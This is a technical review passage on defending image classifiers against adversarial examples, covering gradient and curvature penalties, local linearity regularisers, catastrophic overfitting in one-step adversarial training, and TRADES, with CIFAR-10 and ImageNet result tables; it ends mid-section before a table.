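$$\nabla_\theta \|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\nabla_x L$$

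The software needs only the product of the matrix of second derivatives with one vector, so it never builds the full matrix. It must still store and differentiate a much larger computation than usual. Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, gave general rules that often need less time and memory than standard automatic differentiation.

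Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the second derivatives. They compute the gradient's direction $d$, treat it as a constant, and measure how much the loss changes over a short step $h$ along it:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Training then needs only two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. On their CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

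For the $\ell_1$ version, $d$ is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so $x + hd$ is an FGSM example with a tiny perturbation. With their $h$ of 0.01 and CIFAR-10 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each value moves by about 0.05/255. The method is close to one-step adversarial training, except that it magnifies the effect of a tiny perturbation instead of using a full-sized one.

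### Ross and Doshi-Velez

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early test of the squared $\ell_2$ penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a dataset of letters in different fonts, and compared the penalty with defensive distillation and FGSM training. They measured accuracy under FGSM and a one-step targeted version of it, using examples made on each network to attack all the others.

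They concluded that the penalty improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but that holds only for some transferred examples. Against FGSM images made on other kinds of network, FGSM training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in training, and the penalty was generally better for larger ones. But images made on the penalised network fooled every network, including the penalised one. An attacker without access to the defended model could therefore train their own penalised network and transfer the examples.

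The gradient penalty made a network's own gradients more useful to an attacker, which is at least the opposite of what gradient masking does. Heavy label smoothing, by contrast, had made those gradients almost useless to an attacker.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran two iterative attacks, but judged the results by eye and with a study of 11 people, because the altered digits often looked like the attacker's target. On MNIST, participants chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of images made on the penalised network and 2.0% of those made on an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that the penalised network relied on features that people also use, although the study was small and did not include adversarial training. No test measured accuracy under PGD.

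They also tried penalising the input gradient of the prediction entropy, which doesn't require labels. It seemed to have no effect.

### Finlay and Oberman

Finlay and Oberman started from a bound on the smallest successful perturbation. Let $\ell(x)$ be the highest wrong-class output minus the true-class output, so that a positive value means a mistake. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest amount by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear approximation within a distance $\epsilon$ of any image. No perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can then cause an error if

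$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon$$

A robust classifier therefore needs a wide gap, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. Ordinary training widens the gap and the penalty shrinks the gradient. Finlay and Oberman argue that finite differences also reduce the linearisation error, though only over the short step $h$.

Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a large network, so the paper estimates it by sampling, and the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%. The paper acknowledges that the estimate fails on some images.

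The attacks were PGD, C&W, the gradient-free Boundary attack and LogBarrier, which searches along the decision boundary. For each of 1,000 images, only the best attack result counted. The table converts the reported CIFAR-10 error rates to accuracy and gives training time on one GPU.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared $\ell_1$ penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
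| Squared $\ell_1$ penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better than the gradient penalty. At 8/255, that figure holds only for the network trained for the smaller budget. The network trained for 8/255 beats the penalty by almost 13 points, though it loses more clean accuracy. The penalised network still keeps 41.3% accuracy under four varied attacks, one of them gradient-free, which is far more than label smoothing or logit squeezing kept under strong attacks.

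On ImageNet, the robustness gained from the penalty is less impressive than the training time. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with a squared $\ell_2$ penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They measured top-five accuracy, which is lenient. The more robust of their two penalised networks scored 89.7% on clean images, 47.2% at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255, while the ordinary network scored 9.8% at 2/255. They did not compare against an adversarially trained ImageNet network because training one would have taken too long.

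### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison with a much stronger network. They used a Swin Transformer, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, and double backpropagation on the plain $\ell_1$ norm:

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255, and $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order formula gives for an attack of 4/255, so to first order this is adversarial training at 6/255.

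They compared it with a leading adversarial training recipe that uses three PGD steps, and tested both with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

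The penalty keeps 92% of the robust accuracy at 4/255 using 63% of the computation. Raising its weight increased accuracy under attack to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

These figures are much more convincing than earlier results for penalties because they come from AutoAttack. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. White-box PGD with 100 steps left the penalised network with about 54% accuracy, while examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59%. A white-box attack should be the stronger of the two when gradients are not masked. An adaptive attack could still lower accuracy further, but none of these results suggests masking.

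On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a penalised ResNet scored 39.60% under AutoAttack and an adversarially trained one scored 42.05%, but the penalised network was eight points more accurate on clean images. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, with only 69.81% clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87% clean accuracy and scores about 44% under AutoAttack.

How much less computation the penalty needs also depends on which form of adversarial training it is compared with. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty, eight for three-step adversarial training and four for one-step. When they tried one-step training on the Swin Transformer, it suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57 it scored 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The gradient penalty did not collapse, even though the two methods match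 to first order.

### Why ReLU networks struggle

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the network's activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. The standard choice, ReLU, returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Swin Transformers use GELU, a similar curve with no sharp corner. SiLU is another smooth activation. To test their explanation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activations in a ResNet-50 and trained each version with the same recipe. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

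| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improve results by one or two points with adversarial training and by more than 23 with the gradient penalty. The ReLU network does poorly with the penalty because it never learned to classify clean images properly, not because a better attack broke it.

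Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent may fail to reduce the penalty. A ReLU unit has a slope of either 0 or 1, so the input gradient of a logit is a product of weight matrices with some units switched off. When a weight update flips a unit, the input gradient jumps, but the derivative used for the update does not account for the jump. With GELU or SiLU, the slope changes gradually, so the derivative includes the effect of that change.

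Finlay and Oberman still got a useful gain with ReLU on CIFAR-10. The ResNet comparison used one penalty weight and one training recipe for all three activations, and a gentler setting might have suited ReLU better. Even networks with smooth activations failed to train when the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

In adversarial training, smoother activation functions do not always make a model more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends and found the best AutoAttack results when its maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard SiLU, at 0.5, and GELU, at about 0.8, are well below that range. Yu and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, which may favour a different amount of curvature.

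### Concentrating gradients on edges

The input gradients of robust networks tend to look like the image, with large values along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between gradient size and edge strength, both on a logarithmic scale. It was about $-0.45$ for the ordinary Swin Transformer and $+0.56$ for both the penalised and the adversarially trained ones.

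To test whether this pattern causes robustness, they trained a network to produce it without penalising the gradient's size. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and computed the input gradient of that class's logit. They added a loss term that was lower when this gradient pointed in the same direction as a map of edge strength. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter about three fifths of the adversarially trained network's score.

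Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues read this as evidence that image-like gradients themselves produce robustness. Another possible explanation is that the training also aligns the gradients of the likely classes with one another, because the edge map is the same whichever class is picked. This alignment by itself makes the logit gap harder to close, but they did not measure it.

An image-like input gradient is not enough to make a network robust. One network, trained to match the absolute value of its gradient to the image's edges, produced the right pattern but flipped the gradient's sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust.

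### Cheaper variants since 2025

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the ImageNet result. More recent work penalises other quantities. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the largest Euclidean length of any row of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The method estimates this length without building the matrix, and the penalty adds almost no training time when it is updated only every few iterations. It improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but tests with those two attacks can't rule out masking.

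Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, train without input gradients. For each input, they rewrite each ReLU layer as the identity minus a correction along a single direction. They carry these directions back through the weight matrices to get one sensitive input direction per hidden layer, then penalise the network's response along those input directions during training. On MNIST, removing the sensitive directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, compared with 25.42% when the same number of random directions was removed.

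The training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, the resulting networks matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. These budgets are very small. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, so 2% is about 0.18, while the C&W attack needed a perturbation of 1.76 on average to make an ordinary network predict a chosen wrong class. At larger budgets, the method falls behind adversarial training. Johnson and Rim attribute this to perturbations leaving the region where their linear description holds.

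### A small gradient beside an adversarial example

Any penalty on the gradient at $x$ constrains the slope only at that point, so a decision boundary can still lie nearby. Suppose that the logit gap at a distance $t$ along some direction is $2\cos(\pi t/0.06)$. At the image, the gap is 2 and its slope is zero, so the first-order estimate puts the decision boundary infinitely far away in that direction. But the gap reaches zero at $t = 0.03$, which is inside the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

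Training on one-step attacks can produce a loss surface whose gradient misleads those attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plots the loss of networks trained this way and finds sharp curvature close to the data points. A one-step attack that follows the gradient there produces perturbations that don't fool the network, although adversarial perturbations exist nearby.

The gradient is accurate only over a very short distance. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) measured how far an image can move in a random direction before a network's internal representation of it departs by 10% from the linear prediction. For seven trained networks, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is a typical pixel change of 1/255. Adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 did no better, at 0.20 to 0.23, and an attack of 4/255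 goes roughly twenty times as far. As the training budget grew, the predicted response shrank enormously, but the distance over which the prediction was accurate did not increase.

A gradient penalty can therefore work at normal budgets only if flattening the surface at the training images also flattens it further away from them. This mostly happened with the Swin Transformer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length on clean images, 0.31 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and almost the same curvature. When they moved from each image towards an adversarial version of it, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. This fits the AutoAttack results, in which adversarial training leads by 0.4 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

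The penalised network may overfit to clean images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a related problem on CIFAR-10, where gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. More training data might help. Controlling the loss further from each image requires a penalty that also measures how the gradient changes as the input moves away from that image.

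## Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

A low loss slope at a training image protects the image only if the slope stays low out to the edge of the perturbation budget. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. Some regularisers penalise curvature directly, and others penalise the error of a linear approximation to the loss. The first of these penalties were proposed as replacements for adversarial training, but later versions are mostly used to prevent failures in the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute.

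### How curvature shortens the distance

Near an image, a quadratic approximation describes the loss better than a linear one:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $g$ is the input gradient of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature along one direction. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue, and let $c$ be the loss margin, the amount by which the loss must rise before a two-class network changes its answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved that if the quadratic is exact and $\nu$ is positive, the smallest successful perturbation has a Euclidean length of at least

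$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

At a distance $r$ from the image, the loss has risen by at most $\|g\|r + \nu r^2/2$. The bound is the distance at which this expression reaches $c$. The table gives the bound for a loss margin of 1.

| Curvature $\nu$ | Bound with gradient norm 1 | Bound with gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
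| 12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

At a curvature of 12, reducing the gradient to zero raises the bound only from 0.33 to 0.41, while removing the curvature and leaving the gradient unchanged triples the original bound. For the earlier logit gap of $2\cos(\pi t/0.06)$, which has zero slope at the image, a quadratic estimate of the distance to the decision boundary gives 0.027, close to the true distance of 0.03.

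Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which equals the lower bound when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 expected for two random directions. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the quadratic model, though a real loss surface may depart from that model within the perturbation budget.

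### CURE

The same fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE (curvature regularisation) to test whether this reduction was a cause of robustness or a by-product. CURE lowers curvature without training the network to classify adversarial images.

Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, but its product with one vector needs only two gradients:

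$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

A finite step $h$ also suits the purpose better than exact second derivatives. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the slope changes substantially over the distance an attack covers.

Averaging over many directions would take too much computation, and only a few eigenvalues were large. CURE therefore uses one direction that usually has high curvature, the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty is

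$$\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

CURE uses an FGSM example, but penalises only the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at the image. Although the penalty covered only one direction, curvature averaged over random directions also fell during training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs. They raised $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and held it there. The penalty weight was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a wide residual network. A step of 1.5 moves each pixel value by 0.027. On the paper's stated 0–255 scale, this would be a tiny fraction of one grey level. On a 0–1 scale, it would be about 7/255, which fits much better with the aim of measuring curvature over the attacker's range.

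The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with 20-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The paper describes these results as on par with adversarial training, which is generous, since CURE trails by 7.4 points on one network and 4.4 on the other. Still, the gain over ordinary training is large for 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

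The robustness of the CURE networks also appears to be real. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%. The gradient-free SPSA attack was slightly weaker, as expected, and left it at 44.5%. AutoAttack later cut accuracy to 38.50% on the wide network and 33.70% on the ResNet-18, compared with 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The Square attack alone left the wide CURE network at 47.69%, so none of these results suggest gradient masking.

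### The local linearity regulariser

CURE compares the gradient at two points, so the surface can still bend elsewhere within the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the whole budget for the point where a straight-line prediction of the loss is worst. Their local linearity measure is the size of the error there:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

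For every perturbation within the budget, it follows that

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$$

Unlike the curvature bound, this does not assume that the loss is quadratic. In the earlier two-class example, with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of 40, the true rise in the loss at 8/255 is 0.26 and the predicted rise is 0.15, so $\gamma$ is 0.11.

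The training objective penalises both parts of the bound:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails most. Qin and colleagues call this the local linearity regulariser, or LLR. They use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the penalty needs a smooth loss.

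A network can lower a gradient penalty by becoming overconfident, without removing its adversarial examples. The first term penalises such a network, provided that training finds the right perturbation. Suppose that the gradient difference is 100 instead of 40, so that an adversarial example lies within the budget. Multiplying the logits by ten then cuts the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient from 11.9 to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but the adversarial example remains. $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 11.4, because the loss at that example is now far higher than a linear estimate from the tiny gradient.

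Finding the point where the loss departs most from linearity requires an inner search, much like the one in adversarial training. Each step follows the difference between the gradient at the current point and the gradient at the image, the quantity that CURE penalises, so it takes about as much computation as a PGD step. The search may need fewer steps than in adversarial training, because the penalty is meant to keep the loss surface simple enough to search.

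On CIFAR-10 this held for very short searches. With two search steps, a wide network had 0% accuracy under a strong attack after adversarial training and 44.50% after training with LLR. With one step, LLR reached only 1.60%.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods with the same architecture and activation function. One of these methods, TRADES, penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and adversarial images. Their strongest attack, MultiTargeted, ran 200 steps towards each wrong class from 20 random starting points. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255.

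| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Untargeted, 200 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training scores highest in every column except the last, where its score drops by five points and LLR's drops by less than two. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may slightly mask gradients. CURE scores several points higher here than in its original tests, which shows how much architecture and training schedule matter.

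A deeper LLR network had 52.81% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. AutoAttack later measured 52.84%, the only case in its original comparison where it did not lower the reported accuracy. In the same comparison, a published TRADES network had 53.08% accuracy at almost the same budget. LLR's reported accuracy was therefore about right, but its lead over TRADES in the table does not show that it was the better method in general.

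LLR's computational saving is less clear on CIFAR-10. The network in the table was trained with 10 search steps per batch and the deeper one with 15, at least as many as in standard adversarial training. Updating the weights also requires double backpropagation, because the penalty contains an input gradient.

The saving is much larger on ImageNet. Training a ResNet-152 on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours using LLR with two search steps, compared with 36 hours using adversarial training with 30 steps. At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLR's accuracy was 47.0% under the untargeted attack and 72.7% on clean images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and left out the MultiTargeted attack, which would have had to target each of 1,000 classes. At 16/255, LLR needed ten search steps. Its accuracy was 6.1% under attack, and its clean accuracy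 was 13 points lower than that of adversarial training.

Qin and colleagues also proved that, for cross-entropy, a small $\gamma$ limits how much the gradient can raise the loss, up to an approximation error. Penalising $\gamma$ alone should therefore give some robustness, and it achieved robust accuracy of 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% on ImageNet. Adding the gradient term raised these figures by 1.75 and 5.7 points, respectively.

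### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a single FGSM step also relies on linearity. If the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, one step finds a nearly worst-case perturbation. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns a loss surface so curved that the step no longer finds a harmful perturbation, and the training loss falls without any gain in robustness.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a sudden loss of robustness in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the one at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the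 image no longer predicted the gradient at nearby points.

This can happen even in a shallow network. In a network with one layer and four filters, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and Rice avoided the collapse by starting FGSM from a random point, and suggested that this worked by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation holds. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while a full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. All three runs stopped before any collapse. At a budget of 10/255, training with a random start also collapsed.

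Teymourian and colleagues still think varied perturbations play a role. After a collapse, they attacked the network with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They conclude that the network had overfitted to a fixed step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main evidence against variety came from ten-step PGD, which worked equally well when every pixel had to move by the full budget. This shows that a multi-step search does not need varied perturbations, but one-step training might still benefit.

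### GradAlign

To keep one-step training from collapsing, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty compares only the directions of the two gradients, so the network cannot lower it simply by shrinking them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs. Each network faced the budget it was trained for.

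| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a gradient-norm penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevent the collapse. At 16/255, the gradient-norm penalty sometimes fails, and GradAlign does best. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. At 8/255, it lowered the random-start network's accuracy by a similar amount, to 42.80%, so GradAlign's advantage does not seem to come from masking.

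GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, two-step PGD is a better choice because it is slightly more accurate and takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as FGSM. The penalty is more useful at larger budgets, where two-step PGD often collapses. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD raised its accuracy at 16/255 from 9.92% to 29.80%.

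Training with GradAlign but without FGSM examples did not make the network significantly more robust. A loss surface can be almost perfectly linear and still steep, in which case one FGSM step easily finds an adversarial example. The robustness comes from training on FGSM examples, and the penalty keeps FGSM accurate during that training.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the need for double backpropagation. Their penalty, ELLE, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a random point between them, then checks whether the loss there lies on the straight line joining the other two:

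$$\big|L\big((1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b\big) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\big|^2$$

This penalty contains no input gradients, so training needs only three extra forward passes and ordinary backpropagation through them. For a smooth network, the quantity inside the bars is approximately $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$ times the curvature term along the line between the points. FGSM training took 5.06 minutes alone, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. A variant, ELLE-A, starts the penalty weight at zero, raises it whenever the error is unusually large, and then lets it decay.

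Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several linearity penalties as one-step training methods. The table gives each method's CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack. The LLR result is not a fair test of the original method because they replaced its inner search with a random perturbation.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR with random perturbations | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
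| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 24.77% |

The penalties perform similarly at both budgets, and PGD is clearly ahead at 16/255. GradAlign had scored 20.56% at 16/255 in its designers' tests, higher than any penalty in the table, so small differences here probably depend on tuning. ELLE's main advantage over GradAlign is speed.

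The ELLE penalty also prevented collapses that appeared only with longer training or larger perturbation budgets. After 200 epochs at 26/255, a wide network trained with N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, had 0.00% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 14.25% for the ELLE network. At 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse and had higher accuracy than ELLE (41.86% compared with 39.41%), so the penalty can slightly lower robustness when there is no collapse.

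Like GradAlign, ELLE works poorly without adversarial examples in training. On SVHN at 12/255, its accuracy under PGD was 5.07% when trained only on clean images and 32.17% when FGSM was added. LLR did much better without training on adversarial labels because it searches for the worst departure from linearity. A random perturbation barely changes the logit gap, so it is a poor guide to how the loss changes in the direction an attacker would choose.

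### Is linearity necessary?

Several later methods prevent catastrophic overfitting without a linearity penalty. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified GradAlign step by step and found that training on noisy images alone might be enough. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the overfitting but is not necessary. By contrast, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) attributes the overfitting to FGSM's fixed perturbation size and derives another penalty on the linear approximation error.

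More recent work often uses linearity as a warning signal instead of penalising its absence. Teymourian and colleagues measure the alignment between the input gradients before and after the FGSM step. This adds little computation because training already produces almost everything it needs. In one run, the alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, uses a related measure to choose the step size, shortening it when the loss surface bends. It also varies the step randomly from pixel to pixel.

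*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm used for the FGSM step, which adds only 2% to the training computation. With a noisy start and a consistency term, this method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to the network losing features that several classes share.

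*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse in weight space. A running average of the weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far.

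This reset fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. Pan combines it with two penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial logits, one of them the squared distance used in adversarial logit pairing. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. A ResNet-18 trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 over four runs. CURE, which used no adversarial training, reached 33.70% on the same type of network.

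## Regularisers combined with adversarial training

GradAlign and ELLE keep one-step adversarial training from collapsing. Other penalties aim to improve multi-step adversarial training, which is usually stable without them. Since that baseline is already robust, the gains tend to be a few percentage points, and changing the attack or training schedule can create or remove a gain of that size.

### TRADES

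The best-known of these methods is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across it.

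Lowering a classifier's natural error can raise its error under attack. Suppose the input is a single number and the true label alternates between neighbouring stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

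TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the standard loss on the clean image. $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the trade-off between the two terms. Training uses PGD to search for $\delta$, starting from a little random noise because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image.

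Adversarial logit pairing is similar to TRADES, but it builds its adversarial images by raising the classification loss, whereas TRADES builds them by raising the same divergence it penalises. With either method, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its logits. For example, if a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 on a clean image and $-1$ on the perturbed one, the TRADES divergence is 0.83. Halving every logit cuts it to 0.26 without changing either prediction.

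The table shows how $\beta$ affected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

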